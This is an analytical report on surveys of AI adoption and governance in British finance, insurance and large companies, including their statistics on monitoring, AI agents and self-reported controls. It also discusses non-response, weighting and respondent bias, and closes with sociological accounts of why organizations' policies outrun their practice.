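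In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators put primary responsibility for AI on the regulated financial firm, but only 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors did. Firms and vendors most often preferred to assign responsibility case by case. A bank could therefore assume that its supplier has tested a model while the supplier assumes that the bank will.

### Does it matter if most uses are minor?

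A firm could argue that it doesn't need to monitor every system. The regulators ask firms to rate each system's materiality, meaning how much it matters to their customers, decisions or solvency, and firms rated only about 7% of systems as high. A bank might sensibly check its credit model every day but not monitor a tool that tidies up meeting notes.

The figures on agents give this reply some support. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had given them broad autonomy to start and carry out actions with little human involvement. The most common agents helped with office productivity and coding. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for any of the most sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers.

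The reply depends on monitoring being missing mainly where it matters least, which percentages of firms cannot show. It also depends on ratings that the firms assign themselves. Under the Bank of England guidance for 2024, a rating could include measures of size, such as the money or number of customers involved, and judgments about the system's importance to business decisions and to the firm's solvency and financial performance. Two banks could therefore rate the same chatbot differently. Much of the rating also concerns consequences for the firm rather than its customers. A tool that wrongly turned down 300 loan applicants would harm them, but might barely affect a large bank's income.

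Firms also have a reason to rate their systems low if a high rating brings more work, as Dutch government bodies did when they classified their own AI. There is no direct evidence that British firms have rated systems low for this reason.

The number of important systems grew even though their share fell. Firms rated 16% of systems as high in 2024 and 7% in 2026, yet Wraight notes that the absolute number rose. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled. For example, if firms had reported 100 systems in 2024, 16 of them important, they would need to report at least 229 in 2026 for 16 to be 7% of the total. Part of the increase comes from having 196 respondents instead of 118. The share fell because firms reported many more minor systems, not because they reported fewer important ones.

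Firms were also more likely to rate AI systems as highly important if they were bought in, although these are the systems they understand least. Suppliers provided 39% of all systems but 53% of those rated high. Since firms rated 7% of all systems high, these shares imply that they gave that rating to about 9.5% of bought-in systems, compared with 5.4% of in-house ones.

Rating systems one at a time can also miss the effect of many failing together. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported, so an outage at one of them could stop hundreds of minor tools on the same day. A bank might also rate a coding assistant as minor because it only makes suggestions to programmers, even though some of its code ends up in the payments system. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that software engineering was the industry's most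 mature use of AI, fully deployed at 42% of firms, and warned that the volume and speed of AI-written code make manual review less and less effective.

The 2% figure for autonomy leaves out the 46% of firms whose agents can carry out actions within predefined rules. These agents have less freedom, but if a rule is wrong, an agent can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone checks. The figure also can't be used to measure change since 2024. The regulators reported 2% for full autonomy that year too, but as a share of AI uses rather than of firms.

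The reply is fairly convincing about the present, since very few firms let agents move money or decide what happens to a customer, but it is a poor reason to delay monitoring. According to DIGIT, 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, and 34% would if firms carried out their plans. In its response to a parliamentary inquiry, the Bank of England said its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, expected the risks from advanced AI to increase, "potentially rapidly". The committee asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

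### Surveys beyond Britain

The Cambridge survey had a wider reach than the British one and defined adoption more loosely. With support from the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, researchers collected answers online between October 2025 and January 2026 from 203 financial technology companies, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators. They recruited through partner organizations, direct contact and LinkedIn. They caution that participation was voluntary, that nobody verified the answers and that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. The sample also leans towards smaller firms, and 37% of the financial firms had fewer than 50 employees.

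About 81% of these firms were adopting AI at some level, close to the British 86%, but only 40% had moved beyond pilots. The difference is larger for agents. Cambridge reports that 52% of firms were adopting them, including 29% that were still running pilots. The remaining 23% compares with 80% of British firms that had deployed agents. The British survey came at least six months later, and its figure for agents covers only the firms that completed the long form, so the comparison is weak evidence that British finance is ahead.

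About two-thirds of the firms in the Cambridge survey did not monitor their AI for bias or discrimination. If that share includes firms with no AI, about 59% of adopters did not monitor for bias. Both figures are worse than the British finding that about half of firms monitor live systems, but they cover only bias monitoring, which a firm that uses AI only to write software may not need. Many firms do need it, since about 54% were at least piloting AI in credit risk modelling, where bias can affect who gets a loan. If the two-thirds and the 54% are shares of the same group of firms, at least a fifth of that group were using or testing AI for credit risk without monitoring any of their AI for bias.

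There was a similar gap in explainability. Nearly four in five regulators considered it critical or important to their objectives, but only half of firms had adopted methods for explaining AI decisions.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance regulator, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). According to iason (2026), these companies wrote an estimated 80% of EU premiums. About 65% of the insurers used generative AI. In its announcement of the results, EIOPA (2026) reported that 49% had a dedicated AI policy, up from a quarter in 2023.

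The British figure for policies is almost twice as high, at 94%, but it includes general principles and standards, which take less work than a dedicated policy. The British respondents were also volunteers from across finance. In the European survey, at least 16% of insurers used generative AI without a dedicated policy, since 65% used it and only 49% had a policy. The true share is higher if some insurers wrote a policy before they started using generative AI. Some insurers without a dedicated policy may apply their ordinary rules for IT and risk.

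Many insurers had also got no further than a policy. The law firm DLA Piper notes that far fewer had adopted comprehensive AI governance. EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, was more positive, describing a gradual expansion with strong human oversight and updates to risk management. Most insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage, so they had time to set up monitoring before their systems went live.

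## What surveys across industries show

Hospitals and financial firms use more AI than most organizations, and their regulators expect them to check it. Surveys that include hotels, shops and manufacturers find lower adoption. A British government survey in early 2026 found that 32% of businesses used AI, compared with 86% of the financial firms that responded to a Bank of England survey.

### Why adoption rates range from a quarter to 88%

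The 32% comes from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). Interviewers surveyed a representative sample of 3,503 UK businesses by telephone between 7 January and 21 April 2026, then spoke to 50 of them at greater length. The questions covered adoption, AI usage policies, human oversight and the difficulty of deploying AI safely. Businesses without AI have little to report on the last three subjects, so the useful answers on those come from roughly 1,100 businesses.

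Other surveys of British businesses give higher figures. Business Matters' *How UK Businesses Can Prepare for Responsible AI Use* (2026) reports the estimate from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The insurance broker Gallagher (2026) commissioned a poll of business leaders in late 2025. *Major jump in tech adoption*, from ISER, a research institute at the University of Essex, covers small and medium-sized firms. Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026) gives results from Intuit, which sells accounting software to small businesses. Beyond Britain, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026, with help from central banks and money from research funders. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports the US Census Bureau's figure.

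| Survey | Businesses covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | US businesses | About 25% |
| UK government | UK businesses | 32% |
| ONS | UK businesses | About 35% |
| Gallagher | UK businesses | 49%, in parts of the business |
| ISER | UK small and medium-sized firms | About half |
| Yotzov and colleagues | US, UK, German and Australian firms | 69% |
| Intuit | British small businesses | 88%, regularly |

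Firm size explains some of this range. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger firms are more likely to use AI, so a survey's result depends on how much influence it gives them. The following invented economy has 1,000 firms:

| Size of firm | Number of firms | Staff per firm | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 900 | 4 | 30% |
| Medium | 90 | 50 | 50% |
| Large | 10 | 1,000 | 90% |

If every firm counts equally, 32% use AI. Weighting each firm by its number of staff raises the figure to 68%, because the ten large firms employ more than half of the workers. The weighted figure is the share of workers whose employer uses AI. A poll that interviews mostly large companies and applies no weights will also produce a high figure.

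The mix of industries has a similar effect. In the Census figures, more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with a quarter of all businesses.

Intuit's 88% is probably high because the survey reached unusually digital businesses or because its respondents counted more things as AI. Size cannot explain the figure, since it covers only small businesses, and the word "regularly" should have lowered it by excluding firms that use AI only occasionally. The definition of AI can change a result a great deal. In the Essex study, about half of small and medium-sized firms used AI, but only one in ten had adopted "bespoke" AI rather than generic tools.

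Survey results also depend on who answers. In the first wave of the British government survey, in 2025, interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology. The *AI Adoption Research Report* from DSIT, the science and technology department, acknowledges that this gives no insight into "shadow AI", the tools that staff use without approval. Yotzov and colleagues instead asked mostly chief executives, finance chiefs and senior finance managers, over two-thirds of whom used AI themselves in a typical week. An executive who drafts emails with a chatbot may report that the firm uses AI even when its technology manager, who has never approved an AI system, might report that it does not.

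According to research cited by the ONS, 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, well above the share of US businesses in the Census figures. Part of the difference arises because large employers count for more in surveys of workers, but some of it may be use that managers don't know about. The ONS also found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how much they used AI. Their uncertainty is more worrying than a small business's because they have the most AI to oversee.

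Much of this use is light. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and about nine in ten said it had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years. These firms may warrant less safety concern than a single hospital with a faulty sepsis alert.

Estimates of the gap still depend heavily on the adoption rate used. If half of all adopters failed to monitor their AI, the share of businesses with unmonitored AI would be 16% using the British government's figure and about 35% using Yotzov and colleagues' figure. Combining the adoption rate from one survey with the monitoring rate from another is also risky, because the firms that monitor may be the large ones that only the second survey reached.

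### From written policy to working control

Executive polls contain more detail about safety practice than adoption surveys do, but they mostly cover large companies, and their sponsors often sell advice, training or software for governing AI. Their results also differ on basic questions, such as how many organizations have an AI policy.

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98% had a formal AI governance policy, the highest figure among these surveys. In the AAA-ICDR Institute's survey, 87% of large organizations had formal principles or policies. *Are companies thinking systematically about AI risk?* (PwC, 2026), which draws on the consulting firm's global survey of chief executives, reports that only 51% of companies had formalized their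 approach to AI risk. The lowest figure, 38%, comes from a worldwide poll of practitioners by ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern IT.

Some questions were more demanding than others. A two-page statement of principles would be enough for the AAA-ICDR question, but a company might need a working process before its chief executive would tell PwC that it had formalized its approach to risk. ISACA's figure is for "comprehensive" policies, so respondents are likely to think about what their policies lack. The practitioners it surveyed may also know more about those gaps than a board member does.

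The next table sorts results from these and other polls by the four levels of safety practice: policy, coverage, quality and capacity. EY's September survey is the one described above, and its December survey covered 1,754 senior business and government leaders.

| Level | What respondents reported | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Formal AI governance policy | 98% | EY, September |
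| Policy | Formal AI principles or policies | 87% | AAA-ICDR Institute |
| Policy | Formalized approach to AI risk | 51% | PwC |
| Policy | Comprehensive AI policies | 38% | ISACA |
| Coverage | Governance during development and testing | 72% | AAA-ICDR Institute |
| Coverage | Governance updated for AI agents, among companies with agents | About half | EY, September |
| Coverage | Governance during monitoring after launch | 44% | AAA-ICDR Institute |
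| Coverage | Monitoring, detection and recovery for most or all agents | 6% | EY, December |
| Quality | Know how quickly they could shut down AI after an incident | 44% at most | ISACA |
| Quality | Clear process for escalating problems | 33% | AAA-ICDR Institute |
| Quality | Policies work effectively in practice | 22% | AAA-ICDR Institute |
| Capacity | Adequate AI talent, IT systems or regulatory readiness | 24–27% | AICPA and CIMA |

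Organizations generally report having policies more often than working controls, but comparing figures from different polls suggests more certainty than is justified because each poll asked different people. The AAA-ICDR survey gives better evidence because the same 500 leaders answered every question. For every four organizations with a policy, about one had governance that its leaders thought worked. Another 56% of all respondents described good structures with inconsistent execution, and 20% saw a significant gap between policy and practice.

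Only 37% of AAA-ICDR respondents applied governance when deciding whether a system was ready to deploy, compared with 44% when monitoring it after launch. Among British financial firms, by contrast, reviews before launch were far more common than monitoring afterwards. Some AAA-ICDR respondents may have counted a pre-launch review as part of development and testing, where 72% applied governance. Just 4% applied it when retiring a system, so a tool that everyone has stopped using could keep its access to company data.

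When an AI system misbehaved, 42% of organizations handled the problem informally, case by case, and only 28% had a systematic way to feed the lessons back into their governance. Among organizations with extensive AI deployment, 63% had a clear escalation process, compared with 3% of those with limited deployment. This suggests that the fastest adopters are not always the least careful, and it is consistent with companies building controls only after they have a lot of AI to control. Even among extensive users, which have the most to lose from a serious failure, 37% had no clear escalation process.

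ISACA's poll does not show the same drop from policy to practice. Intelligibberish's *78% of Companies Would Fail an AI Governance Audit* (2026), a secondary account, reports that 56% of the poll's respondents could not say how quickly they could shut down AI after an incident. At most 44% could, slightly more than the 38% with comprehensive policies. A company can know how quickly it could shut down AI without a comprehensive policy, and the drop looks largest when the policy question is easy to answer yes to.

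Even so, the 56% is worrying. A bank that discovers its chatbot is giving customers false information about fees needs to know whether stopping it will take five minutes or two days, because more customers will be misled the longer it runs. To know this, an organization generally needs a named person with the authority to stop the system, and a rehearsal. ISACA also found that 43% were confident they could explain an AI incident to regulators.

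### Agents and rules that staff can bypass

EY's September survey asked about AI agents in particular, which 91% of the companies were piloting or deploying. Twenty-six percent could not detect unauthorized agents operating in their own systems. Since 98% had a policy, at least 24% had a policy but could not tell whether unauthorized agents were breaking it. With 202 respondents, the 26% figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points even if EY drew the sample at random. The figure may also be too low, because a company that has never looked for unauthorized agents could easily believe it would find them.

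In the same survey, 47% said their company had bypassed governance at some point to meet a deployment deadline. This figure doesn't show how often companies do so. If each company had deployed 30 AI systems and had a 2.1% chance of bypassing its rules on each one, the chance that it had done so at least once would be 1 − 0.979³⁰, or 47%. The survey result is therefore consistent with companies following their rules about 98% of the time, but also with half of them ignoring the rules every week. To distinguish these cases, EY would have had to ask how many deployments skipped the process and how important those systems were.

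EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes the December survey, which EY conducted with the research firm Oxford Economics. The survey found that 41% of organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions, while 6% could monitor, detect problems in and recover most or all of their agents. So at least 35% gave agents this authority without having all three controls for most of their agents. These organizations might still have the controls for the few agents with real authority. For example, an organization with controls on two such agents but not on 50 harmless ones would not count toward the 6%.

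The 41% looks high compared with British finance, where at most 9% of firms used agents, or planned to use them soon, for any of the most sensitive tasks. "Material business decisions" is a broader category than executing trades or initiating payments, and could include choosing a supplier or setting a price. But the difference may also mean that lightly regulated organizations give agents more freedom than banks do.

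The accounting firm Grant Thornton surveyed 950 senior business leaders between 13 February and 18 March 2026. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports that, in the survey, 75% of boards had approved major AI investments and 48% had set no expectations for governing AI. At least 23% of boards must therefore have approved major AI investments without setting expectations for governing AI.

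Employees can also introduce unreviewed AI. In an earlier survey by EY (2025), two-thirds of companies let employees develop or deploy their own agents in some form. Only 60% of those companies had formal, organization-wide policies governing this, so about 27% of all companies surveyed allowed it without such policies.

### Who has the skills to check

Unlike most executive polls, the 2025 EY survey also tested what its respondents knew. It asked them to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers, who are responsible for this work, did no better, at 11%. If these respondents are typical, executives' opinion that a policy works deserves less weight than evidence from the staff who apply it.

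McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) points to a similar shortage of knowledge. The consulting firm surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organizations in December 2025 and January 2026. It scored each organization's maturity on a four-level scale, from basic practices to a comprehensive program. The average was 2.3, and only about a third reached level three in governance or in controls for agents. Nearly 60% of respondents called gaps in knowledge and training the main barrier to responsible AI. For almost every type of risk, more organizations considered it relevant than were acting to reduce it, and the difference was especially large for personal privacy and intellectual property.

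Organizations that had made someone explicitly responsible for AI governance scored 2.6 on average, against 1.8 for those without clear accountability. Part of that difference may come from the measure itself, since having someone in charge presumably raises the governance score. Richer companies may also find it easier both to appoint a head of AI governance and to do well on everything else. Naming someone still looks like a sensible first step, since it costs little compared with the $25 million or more that some high scorers invested.

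*Global Survey Reveals Growing AI Adoption Gap* (2026), by the accountancy bodies AICPA and CIMA with North Carolina State University, covers 1,735 executives surveyed in the autumn of 2025. Fewer than one in five smaller organizations had the talent or systems they needed for AI, compared with about half of the 453 organizations whose business had already changed most because of AI. The questions concern readiness for AI in general, so a company could have enough people to build AI and still lack people to review it.

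### When reviews hold up projects

Many managers complain that governance takes too long. In June and July 2026, OneTrust, which sells governance software, and Sapio Research surveyed 1,200 senior decision-makers at organizations with revenues of at least $100 million. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) reports that 96% said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative in the previous year.

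This figure has the same weakness as EY's 47%. If an organization runs 30 projects and governance delays one in ten of them, the chance of at least one delay is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. "Complicated" is an even lower bar, since any review that asks a team to change something complicates its project. Reviews are also partly meant to stop companies from launching faulty products on schedule.

Slow reviews can also do harm. A hospital that waits six months to approve a good sepsis alert may lose patients whom the alert would have saved. In the OneTrust survey, 33% of respondents said staff had resorted to unapproved AI when the official route to a tool was too slow. Slow reviews can therefore increase the number of unchecked tools in use, which reviews are meant to reduce.

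Delay could mean that an organization demands too many reviews or that it has too few people to do them. A simple model of a queue shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose one reviewer can complete ten reviews a month, each taking three days on average, and that requests arrive at random. If c is the number of reviews the reviewer can complete in a month and a is the number of requests, the average time from request to decision is 1/(c − a) months:

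| Requests per month | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days |
| 8 | 15 days |
| 9 | 1 month |
| 9.5 | 2 months |

When requests rise from eight a month to 9.5, the delay quadruples, even though the company has added no rules and each review takes as long as before. Above ten requests a month, the backlog grows without limit. A project manager who waits two months for a three-day review will naturally blame bureaucracy, and might be right if half of the requests concern harmless tools that never needed a full review. The same delay would also occur if every review were worthwhile and the company had bought more AI without hiring a second reviewer.

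Some evidence suggests that organizations lack capacity. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives from January to April 2026, and 70% said business teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track it, according to the same EconoTimes article. Only 11% felt fully prepared for the number of agents they expected. McKinsey's respondents also ranked limited resources and budgets among the largest barriers, along with the gaps in knowledge.

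Only 6% of the AAA-ICDR leaders thought resources were the main thing that set effective governance apart, but this could be consistent with a widespread shortage of reviewers. If nearly every organization is short of them, staffing won't distinguish good governance from bad, even if the shortage slows every organization down.

Other answers from the same leaders suggest that reviewers often get involved too late. IT took part in AI governance decisions at 80% of organizations, while legal and compliance teams did at 35%. A lawyer at a pharmaceutical company told the institute that colleagues on the digital side have often settled about 70% of a new system's scope by the time they involve the legal team. By then, a question about patient consent that would have taken an hour to resolve at the start could force the team to rebuild part of the system. Meeting earlier would fix that better than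 adding reviewers or cutting rules.

In EY's September survey, 92% of the companies that put deployments through formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews led them to change deployment decisions. EY sells such reviews, and the figure does not show how serious the problems were or how many reviews found none. It is still evidence against the idea that reviews are mostly paperwork, because pointless reviews would rarely find anything.

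PwC argues that weak governance holds companies back because leaders without a structured approach to risk confine AI to small, isolated projects. McKinsey found some support for this. Nearly two-thirds of its respondents named security and risk concerns as the main obstacle to expanding their use of AI agents. KPMG surveyed more than 1,750 senior leaders and found better results at companies that had built governance into their work, but did not establish that governance was the cause.

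On balance, a shortage of skilled reviewers and late involvement explain these survey results better than an excess of rules does, but none of the surveys measured how long a request waits and how long the review itself takes. A company could find out by recording three dates for every request: when it arrived, when the review began and when a decision was reached. If most of the time passes before the review begins, cutting reviews of minor tools or hiring another reviewer would help. Skipping reviews of important systems would shorten the queue just as quickly, but those systems would go into use unchecked.

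## How far survey answers can be trusted

Surveys of hospitals, financial firms and large companies mostly rely on one person's unchecked description of an organization's safety practice. Most of the resulting errors probably understate the gap between the AI in use and the AI covered by a safety practice. The main exception is sponsorship, which probably makes the gap look larger, because many of the firms that pay for these surveys sell help with closing it.

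### Who is on the list and who responds

A survey cannot count organizations that are missing from its list. The AHA invites every American hospital, so few are missing, but executive polls start from much narrower lists. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), sponsored by the Australian government, draws on a survey of 418 people from a commercial online panel. All of them influenced AI strategy at organizations that had at least 20 employees and had deployed AI or were deploying it. This leaves out the smallest businesses and any organization where staff use chatbots but nobody decided that they should. Both groups probably have few controls, so omitting them makes the gap look smaller. Even within the index, organizations with 20 to 99 employees had adopted an average of 13 of its 45 practices, while those with 1,000 or more had adopted 16.

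Some organizations on the list won't respond. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, show how to calculate the most that this could matter. If a share r of organizations respond, and a share m of those report a practice, the true share has two limits:

- **Lower limit:** rm, if none of the non-respondents follow the practice.
- **Upper limit:** rm + (1 − r), if all of them do.

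In the 2024 hospital survey, 51% of hospitals responded, and 57% of those with predictive models had evaluated all or most of them for bias. The share among all hospitals with predictive models could therefore be anywhere from 29% (0.51 × 0.57), if none of the hospitals that didn't respond had done so, to 78%, if all of them had. The upper limit rises to 89% if the 21% of respondents who answered "don't know" also work at hospitals that had done so. These figures apply the overall response rate to hospitals with predictive models, which probably responded more often than others, so the true range is likely to be somewhat narrower.

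This wide range is a worst case, and reasonable assumptions, which readers can judge for themselves, can narrow it. If non-respondents are no more likely than respondents to have done the evaluation, the upper limit falls to 57%. If they are also at least half as likely as respondents to have done it, the lower limit rises to 43%.

Apart from non-response, a random sample can also differ from the whole population by chance. For a result of 50% from the Bank of England's 105 firms, this sampling error is about 10 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/105)). Surveying 420 firms would halve it. But more responses don't narrow the range due to non-response unless the response rate also rises. The hospital figure of 57% has a sampling error of only two or three points, but its non-response range is 49 points wide.

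Those 105 firms also volunteered, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, and the formula doesn't account for this error. Many executive polls report how many people answered but not how many the pollster approached, so nobody can calculate the limits for them. In Dominitz and Manski's example from politics, a *New York Times* poll reported a margin of error of 2.8 points for 1,532 voters, but its callers had tried to reach more than 113,000.

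Two volunteer samples can also agree by coincidence. In Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net*, nearly 250 organizations that assessed themselves online averaged 44 out of 100, one point above the organizations in the index. Fifth Quadrant concluded that 44 was a fair estimate for the country. But 53% of the self-assessing organizations had engaged their leadership on responsible AI, against 28% in the index, and 45% had an AI risk committee, against 33%. Groups that differ this much in their practices could easily both differ from the average Australian organization.

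### What weighting can repair

Weighting, as in the hospital survey, assumes that the respondents in each group resemble the non-respondents. Suppose a country has 100 large hospitals and 100 small ones:

| | Large hospitals | Small hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 100 | 100 |
| Hospitals that respond | 80 | 20 |
| Respondents that monitor their AI | 56 | 6 |
| All hospitals that monitor their AI | 70 | 12 |

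Of the 100 respondents, 62% monitor their AI. An analyst who knows that small hospitals responded less often can correct for this by counting each small hospital five times and each large one 1.25 times, which lowers the estimate to 50%. The true figure is 41%. Weighting by size can't correct the remaining error, because small hospitals that monitor their AI were much more likely to respond than small hospitals that don't.

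Weighting can make an estimate worse. If 60 of the 80 small hospitals that did not respond had monitored their AI, the true figure would be 68%, which is closer to the raw 62% than to the weighted 50%. The weighted estimate would be further off because it depends heavily on the 20 small hospitals that did respond, which in this case were unlike the other 80.

### Which person answers

Executives in different jobs give different accounts of their companies' controls. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) reports a survey of 975 senior executives at companies with revenues above $1 billion. On average, 33% said their organizations had strong controls for AI fairness and bias, but only 18% of chief executives did. The survey appears to compare executives from different companies, so differences between the companies could explain part of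 the gap.

Chief executives may know less about the controls, or they may be more candid because they are not assessing their own work. Most surveys of safety practice go to the people in charge of technology, risk or AI, who have more to lose from an unfavorable answer. This probably makes the gap between safety practice and deployment look smaller than it is.

Executives and employees can answer the same question differently. Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to executives and to American employees. Executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while employees expected a 0.5% increase. These are forecasts about jobs, so they don't show which group would describe safety practice more accurately.

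Evidence from surgery is more relevant. Many hospitals require surgical teams to complete a safety checklist that includes confirming the patient's identity and discussing the expected blood loss. Most health professionals interviewed for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* said that teams reviewed the list incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that it was sometimes marked complete when it was not. An executive who relied on those records would report better practice than the staff who filled them in.

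### What the words mean

The Australian index comes close to comparing organizations' confidence in their AI practices with what they actually do, although the same person reported both. Its best-known result, given in Fifth Quadrant's *Turning responsible AI into practice*, is that 58% of organizations were confident in their human oversight but only 23% said they had fully implemented it.

Much of that 35-point difference comes from which questions are compared. The 58% were confident that people could intervene when a system made an error. The 23% had adopted special oversight measures for AI that learns or acts autonomously, which many organizations may not need. The index's question about "mechanisms to allow human intervention" is a much closer match to the confidence question, and 37% of organizations had such mechanisms. Using that figure reduces the difference to 21 points.

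The index also reports a 33-point gap between confidence and adoption for testing and monitoring, but its own figures give smaller gaps. For testing, 54% were confident and 34% had adopted the practice, a gap of 20 points. For monitoring, 56% were confident and 31% had adopted it, a gap of 25 points. Organizations still claimed more confidence than their practices justified, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

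An overall score can also overstate what an organization has done, because the index awards two points for each practice it has adopted and one for each it plans to adopt. An organization that had adopted nothing but planned to adopt everything would score 50 out of 100, which is above the national average and enough to place it in the "Implementing" category.

Wording can also make practice look worse than it is. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop on the requirements of the EU's AI Act, where development teams found they were already "doing governance" without recognizing it as compliance. To meet one requirement, telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, the teams only had to document what they already did. If a survey had asked them before the workshop whether they had a compliance process, they might have said no. Vague wording can therefore make the measured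 gap look larger or smaller, but broad words such as "monitoring" probably make it look smaller, since a single check could justify a yes.

### Claimed and observed practice

People also shape their answers to suit whoever they think will read them. Fifth Quadrant's data may show this. The panel respondents rated their organizations' capability to build responsible AI at 7.4 out of 10, while organizations that used the self-assessment tool rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9, even though the two groups' overall practice scores were almost the same. Organizations using the tool received a tailored report, which would have been little use if they had exaggerated. The questions were also worded differently, which could explain some of the gap.

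Fifth Quadrant's comparison can't rule out that the self-assessing organizations overstated their progress, because both scores it compared were self-reported and could both be too high. Fifth Quadrant concluded that the organizations were not overstating, since their self-assessment of 5.9 out of 10 was close to their practice score of 44 out of 100. Measuring overstatement requires comparing what organizations claim with what they do.

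No published study appears to have checked answers to a survey of AI safety practice against a more objective source, but medicine has many such studies. *Evidence of self-report bias in assessing adherence to guidelines* (Adams, Soumerai and colleagues, 1999) reviewed 326 studies of whether clinicians followed guidelines. Ten had comparable figures from clinicians' own accounts and from a more objective source, such as prescriptions or medical records. Clinicians overstated their adherence in 87% of the 37 comparisons, and the median overstatement was 27 percentage points. Records sometimes omit work that clinicians did, but Adams and colleagues thought this could not fully explain such a large and consistent difference.

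More recent studies of hand hygiene show how much the overstatement varies. In *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one's hand hygiene compliance?*, Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues (2022) compared survey answers from 93 physicians and 225 nurses at six German hospitals with observations on the wards. An aseptic task is one that must stay free of germs, such as changing a dressing. The last two results in the table come from earlier studies that the paper cites.

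| Group and situation | Said they complied | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, before an aseptic task | 93% | 32% |
| Nurses, before an aseptic task | 93% | 56% |
| Physicians, after touching a patient | 88% | 75% |
| Nurses, after touching a patient | 88% | 74% |
| Hospital staff in Thailand, overall | 82% | 23% |
| Staff at three other German hospitals, overall | 77% | 75% |

Physicians and nurses gave almost identical answers about aseptic tasks, although nurses complied far more often, so the survey did not show which group was doing better. Overstatement was greatest where compliance was lowest, partly because people who rarely comply have more room to exaggerate. Adjusting for this weakened the pattern, which could then have been due to chance. The observers worked openly, so compliance may have been even lower when nobody was watching.

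Subtracting 27 points from every AI survey result would be a mistake. These clinicians were estimating their own habits, while an executive answering an AI survey reports on a program that other people run. The other German study found hardly any overstatement, so the error varies even for one practice in one country.

A study of surgical checklists in Colorado is a closer parallel, because the hospitals reported on themselves as organizations. More than 90% of those that answered a survey said they had implemented the state's checklist. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), staff at ten hospitals then discreetly observed 854 operations. Teams verified the patient and the procedure at least 95% of the time, but they introduced themselves in only 30% of operations and discussed expected blood loss in 19%. Some of the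 skipped items may not have mattered in routine operations. The hospitals' survey answers were probably true, but they did not show how much of the checklist the teams used.

Computer security has a similar problem. The US Defense Department requires contractors that handle sensitive information to meet 110 security controls. According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the department had relied on contractors' own statements that they met the controls, with government checks in some cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* explains that contractors score themselves and that a perfect score is 110. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) reports that the average score in one survey rose from 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, while contractors' confidence in the accuracy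 of their scores fell.

Outside assessments give some reason for that doubt. MeriTalk reports that 63% of the contractors that had undergone one said they passed at the first attempt, although 97% had hired outside help to prepare. These contractors were presumably among the better prepared, since the department did not yet generally require outside assessments. In July 2026 it paused its plan to require them, pending a review, but kept the self-assessments. The department's own rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), assign "Low" confidence to a score that a contractor generates itself, and surveys of AI safety practice would deserve the same label.

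### Why policies outrun practice

Meyer and Rowan (1977) offered a sociological explanation for this pattern in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They distinguished an organization's formal structure, such as its departments, policies and programs, from its daily work. They argued that organizations adopt structures that society considers proper because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the structures improve the work. Following the formal rules closely can also make the work less efficient. Organizations therefore let the structure and the work drift apart, or "decouple". They avoid inspecting the work too closely and rely instead on what Meyer and Rowan called "a logic of confidence and good faith".

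The argument fits AI governance well. If a company's customers, insurers and regulators ask whether it has an AI policy, it can write one in a few weeks and satisfy them. Holding back every new system until someone has tested it would cost money each time, and outsiders might never notice. The argument therefore predicts that policies will spread quickly while testing and monitoring follow slowly, which is what the surveys of British financial firms and large companies show.

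Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this is only one of two kinds of decoupling:

- **Policy–practice decoupling:** an organization has a policy but does not follow it. A bank's rules require a yearly review of each credit model, and nobody does the reviews.
- **Means–ends decoupling:** an organization follows its policy, but the work has no clear connection to its purpose. The bank completes every review on a form that would never reveal unfair treatment of applicants.

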